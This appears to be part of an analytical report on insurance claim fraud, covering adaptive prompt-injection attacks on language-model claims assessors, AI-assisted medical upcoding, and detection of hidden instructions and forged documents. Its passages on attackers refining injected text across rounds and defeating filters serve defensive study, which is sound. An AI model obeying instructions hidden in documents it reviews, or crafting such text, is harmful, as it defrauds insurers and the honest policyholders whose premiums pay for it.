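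A trained fraud score takes more attempts to work out. If a language model assesses the claim, a claimant can also vary the wording. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) provides some evidence on how much practice helps. It set three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) against each other in 21 invented tasks. One model, the defender, did a job such as assessing a supplier. Another, the attacker, wrote part of what the defender read and tried to cause a forbidden result. The attacker had up to 15 rounds, with access to its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scores. The defender began each round with no memory of the previous ones, much like claims software that treats every submission as new.

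In 945 contests, attackers succeeded in the first round 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, their success rates reached 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and were still rising when the contests ended.

Repetition without learning could produce figures like these, since an attacker with a 0.5% chance on each attempt has about a 7% chance of at least one success in 15. But Jain and colleagues also tested the effect of feedback separately. On three of the tasks, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that could see neither won none of 36 with the same number of attempts. A claimant who finds out why a claim failed is therefore much better placed than one who just tries again.

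Memory also helped the defender. In another test on three tasks, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against a defender with no memory of earlier rounds and 17 of 54 against one with memory. An insurer could get some of this benefit by linking each new submission to the claimant's earlier ones, although this would miss a fraud ring that uses a new name each time.

When the researchers replayed successful sequences against the same model, 67.2% of the trials succeeded again, compared with 11.8% against a different model. A fraud ring with a file that works could therefore reuse it with the same insurer, and perhaps with others that bought the same software.

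Jain and colleagues reduced successful attacks on six tasks from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270 by telling the defender to distrust late additions that contradict the main text. This instruction would suit a claims agent badly, because the agent has to accept genuine corrections.

None of the 21 tasks involves an insurance claim. The closest is an expense reviewer, where the attacker writes the justification for an expense and wins if the software approves it automatically. Attackers never won this task in 15 contests against Opus, and won once in 15 against each of the other two models. They never won a task in which they controlled an invoice. In a third task, a supplier answered a question about its own security, and Gemini gave it a passing score in 7 of 15 contests, while the other two models never did.

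These samples are small, and the attackers could lie and plant instructions as well as choose their words. They also had an easier task than most claimants, because they saw the defender's full reply and could retry freely, whereas an insurance claim requires a policy and leaves a record. The experiment supports the idea that testing a single attempt understates the risk from attackers who try repeatedly, but its percentages are not estimates of the risk to insurers.

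### Medical billing

Medical billing is the best real example of claims adapted to a rule, because the rules are public and clinics submit claims every day. In the United States, a doctor bills an office visit at one of several levels, depending on how complex it was or how long it took. An insurer usually pays a hospital a set amount for each stay based on the diagnosis, and a recorded complication can move the stay into a higher-paying group. *Coding intensity* means how often providers use higher-paying codes. *Upcoding* means using a code that the facts don't support. Coding intensity can rise because of upcoding, sicker patients or more complete records.

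AI tools now write many of these records. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the doctor's note, and coding software searches the patient's record for further diagnoses to bill. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, write that companies first sold scribes as a relief for overworked doctors and later advertised them as a source of revenue. At one oncology practice in Texas, diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that insurers and providers in a working group agreed that coding intensity had risen, particularly in 2025 as scribes spread.

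In the most careful study, scribes alone seem to have a fairly small effect on billing. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) compared 698 doctors at the University of California San Francisco who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. Adopters' weekly billing rose by 1.81 relative value units more than the other doctors' did. These units measure a doctor's services for payment, and the difference is worth about $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare rates. Part of it came from seeing 0.8 more patients a week. The increase per visit was only 0.04 units, and insurers did not refuse more of the adopters' claims. Doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

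Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider, about four times the San Francisco figure. That system's gain could be unusually large, and neither figure measures whether the extra codes were correct.

Insurers have tried to answer that question by comparing codes with treatment. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the rest. The researchers picked the first group for its growth, so it was bound to show a large rise, and the contrast is weaker than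 it looks.

Their evidence on childbirth is better. They looked at a code for anaemia caused by blood loss, which can raise the payment for a birth. At hospitals where use of the code grew by more than 30%, its share of maternity stays rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. There was one transfusion for every five coded cases at the start and one for every ten at the end. At the other hospitals, the code's share rose only from 7.9% to 8.2%. The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so the first part of their increase may have corrected earlier omissions. Such corrections are a weaker explanation for why they then went well past the others. Still, mild anaemia needs no transfusion, so the low number of transfusions can't prove that the diagnoses were false.

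Only patients' charts can settle that, and one insurer checked some. At a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years, fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. This is strong evidence of unsupported codes at that system. But Wennberg and colleagues chose an extreme case, the insurer had an interest in the result, and they don't say whether the hospital used AI. Their only evidence linking AI to coding intensity, throughout the analysis, is that coding intensity rose while the tools were spreading.

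The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association has since published a larger estimate, that insurers paid $942 million more for similar care (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, thinks technology-assisted upcoding is the likelier explanation but concedes that there may be "an element of correct coding".

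### The providers' reply

Doctors and hospitals argue that fuller notes record care they actually gave. Dai and colleagues point out that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how difficult a decision was. A scribe that records the whole conversation will capture some of what they omit or understate. On this view, insurers used to underpay, and the tools have corrected that. Companies that make billing tools also blame the billing system rather than AI, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

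Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* takes a similar position. At six health systems that adopted scribes, the share of new patients' visits billed at the higher levels rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. The analysis attributes this mainly to earlier under-coding, arguing that fraud on such a scale would need a conspiracy across unrelated organisations. That argument is weak, because if every system has the same financial incentive and buys tools designed to raise revenue, they can all drift towards higher codes without conspiring. The figures are limited evidence about scribes either way, because they include no comparison with systems that didn't adopt them, and the rules for coding visits changed in 2021.

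The American Hospital Association (AHA) says in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that hospital patients are sicker, citing an ageing population, the movement of simple cases out of hospitals and a 5% rise from 2019 to 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill patients are. The first two are plausible causes of a gradual national rise. The index is poor evidence because it is calculated from the codes that hospitals submit, so it rises with coding intensity whether or not patients are sicker. An ageing population also cannot explain an eightfold rise in one diagnosis among new mothers at a single hospital system.

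The AHA is more persuasive about how insurers have responded. Since October 2025, the insurer Cigna has automatically reduced many bills for the two highest visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. The AHA objects that insurers often make such cuts without reading the medical records and then reverse them on appeal. A doctor who handles a difficult case but writes a short note gets paid for an easier one. As in the leak example, the insurer has raised the pass mark, which gives the doctor a reason to buy a scribe that writes longer notes. Dai and colleagues call the result a "coding arms race". They expect insurers to lower their basic rates as coding intensity rises, which would leave clinics that adopt the tools late with the lower rates and none of the earlier gains.

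### Health plans that report diagnoses

Insurers sometimes act as claimants themselves. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private health plans to cover people who are mostly over 65, and pays more for members with more recorded illnesses. A plan therefore gains by reporting extra diagnoses, as a hospital does. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) look for a way to decide which plans to audit when nobody knows the true diagnoses.

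In a simple version of their model, a share *d* of a plan's members really have an illness, and the plan reports the share *r* that maximises

r − λ(r − d)²

λ measures how reluctant the plan is to exaggerate. The solution is a reported rate of *r* = *d* + 1/(2λ), so a less reluctant plan adds more. Suppose plan A has healthy members (*d* = 5%) and little reluctance (λ = 10), while plan B has sicker members (*d* = 12%) and more reluctance (λ = 30). Plan A adds 5 percentage points and reports 10%. Plan B adds 1.7 points and reports 13.7%. An auditor who targets the highest reported rate will pick plan B, even though it exaggerates less than plan A.

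Chang and colleagues prove that reported rates alone don't reveal λ, but an auditor can still rank the plans by estimating what each would have reported for the same members. They tested this on synthetic data with 20 plans. When the plans' members differed widely in health, auditing the seven top-ranked plans found 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a method that looks for unusual data. The advantage disappeared when the plans had similar members.

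The test on real data is much less convincing. The researchers lacked data from private plans, so they applied the method to diabetes diagnoses in ordinary Medicare and ranked American states instead of plans. They compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. The strongest positive correlation was with the share of for-profit providers of outpatient physical and speech therapy (0.294, p = 0.036). With 104 comparisons, about five would fall below p = 0.05 by chance, so this is little evidence that the method found gaming.

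The method also assumes that any remaining difference between plans is gaming. A plan whose doctors test more people for diabetes will find more real cases, so it would look as if it were gaming. Hospitals and insurers have the same dispute, and *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) addresses it. Chang and colleagues warn that people could use such rankings to make unfounded accusations, and suggest running the method alongside existing audits for a while without acting on its results.

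### Documentation, selection and fraud

A claim adapted to the decision rule is acceptable if its statements are true and it omits nothing that would change the decision. The claimant's motive is a poor test, since almost everyone who files a claim wants to be paid.

Suppose a new mother loses blood and her test results meet the criteria for anaemia, but she recovers without treatment. Her doctor wouldn't have recorded the anaemia, but the coding software suggests it, and the doctor checks the results and agrees. The hospital receives more money for the same care, but the record is still true and more complete. If the insurer wants to pay only for treated anaemia, it should change the payment rule.

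Selective presentation is harder to judge, because every sentence can be true. A plumber finds a failed joint under a sink and an old stain on the cabinet floor that could have come from months of dripping or from a spilled bucket. The plumber knows the homeowner's policy excludes slow seepage, and reports only the joint. An adjuster who knew about the stain would want to look further, so leaving it out misleads the insurer, even though the leak may well have been sudden. Leaving out an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the cabinet, would not. An honest report would mention the stain and explain why the plumber thinks it is unrelated.

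Fraud requires an intent to deceive, which is difficult to establish when software proposes the false statement. A hospital's coding software might suggest anaemia for every mother whose blood count has fallen, and its doctors might approve the suggestions in batches. At first, the wrong codes may be only carelessness. But if an internal audit finds that four out of five don't meet the criteria, and the managers leave the software unchanged because they want the revenue, they are knowingly submitting false claims from then on, although no employee has invented a diagnosis. Courts don't always decide such questions. Kaiser Permanente, for example, agreed to pay $556 million to resolve the US Department of Justice's allegations of fraudulent coding in Medicare Advantage.

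Scribes may make some of these disputes easier to resolve because they can leave a recording of the visit. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. A recording can show that a doctor never discussed a condition or spent only five minutes with the patient, but it can't show whether a blood count justified a diagnosis.

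## Detecting manipulated claim documents

An insurer can examine a file for signs of tampering or check its contents against sources the claimant doesn't control. Examining the file is cheap enough to do for every claim, but it becomes less effective as forgeries improve. Checking outside sources is less affected by better forgeries, but it takes longer and usually involves other people.

### Comparing what people and software see

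A hidden instruction has to be readable by software but invisible to people, so an insurer can find one by comparing the text extracted from a document with the text visible on its pages. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a program that does this for PDFs and web pages. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to a language model. It then makes an image of the part of the page containing each passage, reads the image with optical character recognition, and raises an alarm only if words from the passage are missing. The program doesn't need to know how the text was hidden, and it found the hidden text in all 26 documents that Murray made with different hiding methods.

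PhantomLint also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that Murray collected, mostly CVs and scientific papers. That result is weaker than it looks, because Murray found many of the documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the program's own list. PhantomLint flagged three of 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, all wrongly, a false alarm rate of 0.09%. Two of the false alarms came from non-English characters that the program misread, and the third from very small print. The conference's organisers had earlier reported hidden instructions in some accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them before publication or PhantomLint missed them.

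The homeowner whose policy excludes slow seepage could get past this program by hiding a sentence stating that the joint failed suddenly. That sentence doesn't resemble an instruction, so the program would never check whether it was visible. An insurer could flag all hidden text instead, but honest claimants' files contain plenty of it. Scanning software, for example, often adds an invisible layer of machine-read text to make the document searchable, and every misread word in that layer would count as a discrepancy.

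The same comparison can expose a forgery that contains no instruction. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (Millet, Valade and colleagues, 2026) reports that France's national health insurer stopped €49 million of fraud involving falsified sick-leave certificates in 2025. In one falsified certificate examined in the paper, the page showed one doctor's name while the text stored in the file still contained another. The comparison will not detect the forgery if the forger removes the old name from the file or submits a photograph of the altered page after printing it.

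### Converting files to plain text

An insurer can also remove hidden text without first deciding whether it is an attack. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for research grants, where applicants write the documents and gain from a good score. The software would strip out metadata, comments, hidden layers and invisible characters, and pass on only the visible text and its section structure.

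It would also record a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, before and after cleaning, and list anything suspicious it found. A claimant who disputes a refusal could use this record to establish which text the software had used. Bicakci presents a design with no test results and concedes that no cleaning program can cover every way of hiding text. Visible instructions and false statements would pass through unchanged.

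Converting a document to plain text destroys evidence, including the colour and position of the text, the file's editing history and any digital signature. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested detectors on 2,919 artificial one-page PDFs, 973 of which contained hidden instructions. Meta's PromptGuard classifier, which received only the extracted text, caught 25% of those 973. A detector that also used the structure of the file caught 971, but wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 clean files.

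The comparison favours the second detector because the researchers had trained it on files from the same generator, while PromptGuard had no such training. The second detector's performance also depended on the hiding method. When instructions were hidden as acrostics, a method left out of its training, it scored the manipulated file higher than the clean version only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Still, an insurer loses nothing by examining the original file before converting it and by keeping the original afterwards.

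### Classifiers and filters

A classifier labels a whole document as clean or suspicious, while a filter deletes the suspicious part and passes on the rest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model as a filter in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. It receives the developer's request and the outside document, and returns the document without any instructions irrelevant to the request. In fixed tests, it cut the average success rate of attacks from over 40% to 2.2%. It added less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to each task.

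DataFilter interferes little with ordinary work. An agent built on GPT-4o completed 81.4% of its tasks without any defence, 79.4% with DataFilter and 71.1% with PromptGuard. It completed only 36.6% with DataSentinel, a detector that often flagged harmless data as an attack. A claims department using DataSentinel would have to process many honest claims by hand.

An early version of DataFilter, which didn't see the developer's request, blocked every attack in one set of tests by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, but it also deleted many harmless sentences. If a filter deleted a plumber's note about a corrected invoice from a claim, the insurer could pay the wrong invoice.

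Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. DataFilter did little better under the same kind of attack, in which a language model kept revising the hidden text to make it work. The attacks succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 100% without a defence. They assumed full knowledge of the system, which only an experienced fraud ring might come close to having. DataFilter looks for instructions, so it isn't designed to notice a false date of loss or an imitation of the insurer's own inspection record.

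### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector will be wrong in most of its alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 document in 10,000 carries a hidden instruction, and a detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean documents. In a million documents, it would catch 99 of the 100 that carry an instruction and wrongly flag about 5,000 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only about 2% of its roughly 5,100 alarms would be correct.

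In general, if *p* is the share of documents with a hidden instruction, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of clean documents that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When *p* is very small, this depends far more on *f* than on *d*. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one correct alarm in the example, while halving the false alarm rate would remove 2,500 wrong ones.

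A second detector removes most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. If the insurer runs one with the same error rates on the 5,100 flagged documents and acts only on those it also flags, it will catch 98 of the 99 manipulated documents and flag only 25 of the 5,000 clean ones. About 80% of the remaining alarms are then correct.

The table applies the formula to these invented detectors and to two real ones. The last column uses a rate of 1 in 1,400, roughly how often explicit instructions appeared in the hireEZ collection of CVs.

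| Detector | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Alarms right at 1 in 10,000 | Alarms right at 1 in 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 99% | 0.5% | 2% | 12% |
| Two such detectors, independent | 98% | 0.0025% | 80% | 97% |
| PhantomLint | 100% | 0.09% | 10% | 44% |
| Detector in *CrackedPDFs* | 99.8% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 2% |

Two classifiers that read the same extracted text are unlikely to be independent, because a lawyer's letter full of demands could mislead both. If the second wrongly confirmed half of the first one's false alarms, 2,500 false alarms would remain and fewer than 4% of alarms would be correct. It is better to combine different kinds of checks. PhantomLint probably has a low false alarm rate because it checks both how the text reads and whether it is visible.

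An insurer that requires two checks to agree will also miss every manipulated file that either check misses. In the *CrackedPDFs* test, it would miss three-quarters of the manipulated files if it paired PromptGuard with any other detector.

Laboratory false alarm rates can also be too low for real documents. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get a model to break its own rules. The researchers set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, the same threshold wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. If the 0.5% in the example grew by the same factor, fewer than 1% of alarms would be right. An insurer should therefore measure a detector's false alarm rate on its own past documents before relying on it. If 2% of alarms are right, an alarm may justify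 asking the claimant for a clean copy, but not refusing the claim.

### File forensics

Besides the visible page, a PDF records which program made it, which fonts it uses and how many times someone has saved changes to it. An online editor often leaves its name in the file or adds a font of its own. Forensic software turns such traces into a score.

Detection is difficult because a trace that is suspicious in one document can be normal in another. Millet and colleagues' software gave an unaltered letter a risk score of 33 out of 100, or "moderate", mainly because the file lacked a block of metadata that many legitimate programs never write.

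El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues (2026), in *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints*, detect forged PDFs by learning what each issuer's documents normally look like. Their software records the fonts, the program used, the number of revisions and the form of any QR code in genuine sick-leave certificates from one online medical service. It then assigns points to each departure from this profile. A single departure scores 0.9 times its points, and the software flags any score above 49. An unfamiliar font is worth 65 points, so on its own it scores 58.5 and the certificate goes to a person.

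The software flagged all 300 forgeries by careless or moderately careful forgers and none of 60 genuine certificates. But it missed all 60 forgeries in which the forger changed the date using a font already on the page and restored the original metadata. Without the issuer's profile, the software gave every document the same score, whether genuine or forged.

These counts overstate the evidence. The rules are fixed, so every forgery of the same kind from the same issuer gets the same result, and the 300 forgeries amount to five techniques tried on two invented issuers. The method could still suit insurers, who may receive hundreds of invoices a year from one repair shop. They would have to be sure the reference documents are genuine, because the profile accepts any font that appears in just one of them. They would also get many false alarms whenever the shop updated its invoicing software.

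### Detecting generated and edited images

Image detectors look for faint patterns that image generators leave in the pixels. Most research has used pictures of objects and scenes, and the detectors do worse on documents. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested six detectors on both kinds of picture, using the same image generators for each. With the detectors set to flag 5% of genuine pictures, the best one caught 73% of generated scenes but only 59% of generated documents, such as receipts and tickets. If 1 receipt in 100 were fake, about 11% of the receipts it flagged would be fake.

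The traces are also unevenly spread across a document and tend to be clearer where there is a lot of text. Many detectors examine only the centre of an image, which on a receipt may be mostly blank paper.

Compression can remove the traces altogether. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TextRich*, tested five detectors on 6,109 receipts, tables, screenshots and posters made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The best detector caught 81%, and the other four caught between 8% and 17%. When the researchers saved the images as JPEGs at a moderate quality setting, the best detector caught almost none. Many apps compress photographs when people send them, so a fake can lose its traces without any effort by the forger. An insurer can reduce the problem by having its own app upload the original file.

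A general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, caught 85% of the fake receipts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the real ones, but it caught only 7% of the fake tables. The researchers did not test it on compressed images.

Some detectors are less affected by compression. *DailyBench* (2026) reports that a newer method was still right 74–85% of the time on images from three difficult generators after heavy compression. Such results need careful interpretation because the file format can distort the test. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one detector seemed to improve when images were compressed, but the improvement halved once the researchers had saved all the images in the same format.

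Edits to real photographs, like the crack that someone added to a picture of a van, are harder to detect than fully generated images. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) tested three detectors on photographs in which AI had replaced only part of the picture. The detectors rated a randomly chosen edited picture as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen genuine one between 57% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Compression hardly changed these results, which were already not far above chance. The detectors did worst on small edits and on edits that matched the surrounding light and texture, as a well-made fake dent would.

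A forger can also display a fake receipt on a screen and photograph it. The new picture comes from a real camera and has real metadata, so a detector has to look for signs of the screen instead. For testing such detectors, *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) provides 497 photographs of real receipts and 804 of receipts shown on screens.

### Signed records of where a file came from

An insurer can look for proof of origin instead of signs of forgery. The best-known standard for photographs comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record of how the picture was made or changed, together with a hash of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the picture without adding a new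 signed entry, the hash no longer matches.

The signature proves which device or program signed the file, but not that the scene was real. A camera will sign a photograph of an image on a screen. It will also sign a genuine picture of damage that happened before the policy began, although a trustworthy date in the record could expose that.

A missing provenance record is weak evidence of fraud, because many devices don't produce one and apps often remove it. Suppose 1% of claim photographs are fake, none of the fakes has a valid record, and 20% of honest photographs have one. Fakes would then make up 1.25% of the photographs without a record, compared with 1% of all photographs. If 95% of honest photographs had a record, that figure would be about 17%. Provenance records will become more useful as more honest people have them, but until then they mainly help to clear the claimants who have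 them.

For invoices and medical certificates, the issuer's digital signature is more useful than a camera's because it can cover the facts that matter, such as the patient's name, the dates and the amount. El Jakani and colleagues recommend relying on data signed by the issuer wherever they exist, though most sick-leave certificates in France have no such signature. They also cite research showing that people can change what a signed PDF displays without invalidating its signature, so software should read the amount from the signed data rather than from the displayed page. A signature also doesn't prevent a dishonest clinic from signing a false bill.

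### Confirming a document with its issuer

The most direct check is to ask the clinic or garage whether it issued the document. To see why this resists better forgery, suppose that a check of appearance wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine documents. The share of forgeries that it catches cannot exceed

f + D

where *D* measures how much forgeries and genuine documents differ in whatever the check examines, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If *D* is 0.1 and the insurer accepts a 5% false alarm rate, no detector can catch more than 15% of forgeries, however well its makers design it. As forgeries improve, *D* approaches zero and the check becomes no better than picking documents at random. Confirmation doesn't depend on *D*, because a perfect copy of a garage's invoice still has no matching entry in the garage's accounts.

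A small experiment in lending illustrates the weakness of human inspection. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to change the names, addresses and identification numbers in genuine bank statements, pay slips and tax forms. Three people experienced in checking loan documents reviewed the files without being told about the changes. In 132 judgements, they raised only 14 concerns that pointed to a real alteration.

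All 14 came from numbers that didn't match, such as two different account numbers in one statement. The reviewers also complained about the appearance of some pages, but the genuine originals had the same features. The researchers had knowingly left the mismatched numbers in the files, so a more careful forger would have given the reviewers even less to find.

The experiment had only three reviewers, each paid $25 or $30 to check more than 40 files, and it included no genuine files for comparison. The researchers work for a company that sells document checks. The experiment therefore can't establish how often professionals miss forgeries, but it supports the recommendation to seek confirmation from the issuer when a decision depends on where a document came from.

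Confirmation works only if the insurer reaches the real issuer. A forger can print a false telephone number on an invoice, or replace the QR code on a certificate with one that leads to the forger's website, so the insurer should take the contact details from its own records or a public register. Confirmation also fails if the issuer is part of the fraud, since a plumber who agreed to add $500 to the bill will confirm the higher amount.

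Confirmation can take considerable staff time. If an insurer handles 10,000 small claims a month and each confirmation takes 15 minutes, it needs 2,500 hours of work a month, or about 16 full-time employees. At $30 an hour, this costs $7.50 a claim, which is a small part of a $2,400 leak claim but more than half of the $14 that Lemonade spends on handling a pet claim. The delay may matter more to claimants. If a plumber takes two days to answer, a payment that would have taken five minutes takes two days, and some plumbers will never answer.

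Calling a clinic to check an invoice also reduces the patient's privacy. The clinic learns that the patient has made a claim, and its staff may reveal more about the patient's health than the insurer needs. The insurer can reduce this by asking only whether an invoice with a particular number, date and total exists, which the clinic can answer with yes or no. If clinics and garages offered this check as an automatic service, it would also remove most of the delay. Small businesses would be the last to set one up, so the plumber in the kitchen claim would probably still get a telephone call.

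### Comparing claims with each other

An insurer can also check a claim against the other claims it holds, without contacting anyone. Software can look for a photograph that appears in two files, an invoice number that a garage seems to have used for two customers, or a bank account that receives payments for supposedly unrelated people. To find photographs that someone has cropped or resized, the software reduces each one to a short code that changes little after such edits, then compares the codes.

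People are poor at spotting contradictions between files. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers raised a valid concern about 9 of 23 files that contradicted themselves, but only 5 of 78 that contradicted another file. Software can compare every account number with every other, but it would also flag honest people who have several accounts or have recently moved. The experiment did not measure how often this would happen.

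Even a low error rate can produce many false matches when software compares every pair of photographs. An insurer with 100,000 photographs has about 5 billion pairs to compare. If the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, it will produce about 5,000 false matches. Some might be photographs of different kitchens with the same cabinets. The insurer can reduce false matches by requiring a second link, such as a shared telephone number. But honest claims can also share details. For example, every customer of a clinic may submit bills with the same bank account and layout.

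Invoice numbers are useful even when a fraud ring generates new photographs for each claim, because plausible numbers are hard to invent. A garage usually numbers its invoices in order, so an insurer that has seen number 4,210 in March and 4,385 in April can question a March invoice numbered 6,000. But a forger who has a recent genuine invoice can pick a plausible number. Comparing claims is least useful against a person who forges one document for one claim, because there may be no related claim to compare it with.

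## Choosing which claims to investigate

Asking a garage to confirm an invoice may cost only a few dollars, but a full investigation can involve interviews, an inspection and lawyers. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) reports that an investigation cost a large European car insurer €280 on average, while the average claim cost it €1,284. At that cost, an insurer has to be selective. Its choice of which claims to investigate also affects how many false claims it receives, because people cheat more when they expect to get away with it.

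### Checking some claims to keep the rest honest

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) introduced the model of costly state verification. In this model, only the policyholder knows the size of a loss unless someone pays for a check, which always reveals the truth. Before any loss happens, the policyholder and insurer agree which reports will lead to a check and how much each report will pay.

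Townsend first assumes that the insurer either always checks a given report or never does. All unchecked reports must then pay the same amount, since otherwise policyholders would choose whichever of them paid the most. In the best contract, the policyholder bears small losses without claiming, and the insurer checks every claim for a larger one. The cost of checking can therefore explain why policies have deductibles.

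Real insurers pay many claims without checking them, and Townsend's paper also shows why this can make sense. Suppose a false claim would bring in €1,000 and getting caught would cost €4,000. Cheating loses money on average once the insurer checks more than 20% of claims at random, so checking all of them costs five times as much as necessary. A heavier penalty reduces the number of checks needed. With unlimited penalties, insurers would need almost no checks, but the law limits penalties. Boyer (2001), in *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, credits Mookherjee and Png with developing this result in the late 1980s. They showed that random checks can keep everyone honest at a lower cost than fixed ones.

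### The temptation to stop investigating

If random checks deter everyone, investigators never find a fraud, and a manager who sees this could save the cost of the checks by quietly stopping them. Claimants who expect this will start to cheat, so the checks deter people only if the insurer can commit to them in advance. Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, made this problem central to the theory and found that the market outcome depends on whether insurers can credibly commit.

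The simplest model without commitment needs only three quantities. Let *p* be the share of claims that are fraudulent, *c* the cost of an investigation and *t* the payment that the insurer saves when it finds a fraud. Investigating a randomly chosen claim is profitable if

pt > c

If *p* is below c/t, the insurer stops investigating and more people cheat. If *p* is above c/t, the insurer investigates every claim and cheating stops being worthwhile. The two sides are in balance only when

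p = c/t

At the balance point, the insurer gains nothing on average from an investigation, and it investigates just often enough that claimants gain nothing on average from cheating. If an investigation costs €280 and the payment is €1,284, this happens when 21.8% of claims are fraudulent.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- An investigation always finds the truth and always costs the same.
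- A fraudulent claim is entirely false, so the insurer saves the whole payment.
- The insurer keeps none of the penalty.
- Claimants know how often the insurer investigates.
- Enough people are willing to cheat to bring the share of fraud up to c/t.

The last assumption is often wrong, because many people won't cheat even when it pays. The European insurer estimated that 8% of its claims were fraudulent. A random investigation costs €280 and, at that rate, saves an average of €103, so an insurer interested only in immediate profit wouldn't investigate at random.

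The second assumption fails for build-up. If a claimant adds €200 to a genuine loss and the insurer can refuse only that €200, a €280 investigation loses money even if every claimant does the same. The investigation would also lose money on a €250 claim, however common fraud is, because it costs more than the payment. A cheaper check could still be worthwhile. If confirming a document with its issuer costs $7.50 and always exposes a fraud, it pays for itself on $250 claims once 3% of them are false.

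If investigators catch only a share *d* of the frauds they examine, the balance moves to c/(dt). Bourgeon and Picard give an equivalent formula in a footnote, although the inequality printed beside it wrongly implies that weaker investigations reduce fraud. The formula shows how changes in the cost and quality of investigations would affect the result:

| Cost of an investigation | Share of frauds it catches | Fraudulent share of claims at balance |
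|---|---|---|
| €280 | 100% | 21.8% |
| €280 | 50% | 43.6% |
| €28 | 100% | 2.2% |
| €28 | 50% | 4.4% |
| €28 | 10% | 21.8% |

AI might reduce the cost of an investigation by gathering records and comparing documents, though it can't inspect a damaged kitchen in person. If the investigations were just as good, cutting their cost to a tenth would also cut fraud to a tenth. But if the software accepts the same forged documents that the claims agent accepted, and catches only a tenth of frauds, the insurer gains nothing from the lower cost.

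The cost of forgery doesn't appear in the formula. When forging becomes cheaper, the insurer has to investigate more often to make cheating unprofitable, but the balance between its own costs and savings doesn't change, so the share of fraud stays the same. In this model, cheaper forgery raises that share only if it also makes forgeries harder for investigators to recognise. Heavier penalties lead to fewer investigations and also leave the share of fraud unchanged.

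### What commitment is worth

Suppose that being caught costs a claimant €500, forgery is free and nobody minds lying. An insurer that could commit in advance to an investigation rate would deter all fraud by investigating just over 72% of claims, which costs about €202 for each honest claim. If the insurer can't commit, 21.8% of claims are false, and fraud and investigations together add €358 to the cost of each honest claim. In a competitive market, policyholders pay the difference through their premiums.

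An insurer can make its commitment to investigate more believable by building a reputation for toughness over many years or by leaving investigations to an agency shared with other insurers. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989), a paper on income tax audits, shows that a government can do as well as it would with full commitment if it puts a manager in charge of audits and links the manager's pay to publicly observable totals. An insurer could similarly reward its head of investigations for meeting a published investigation rate rather than for recovering money.

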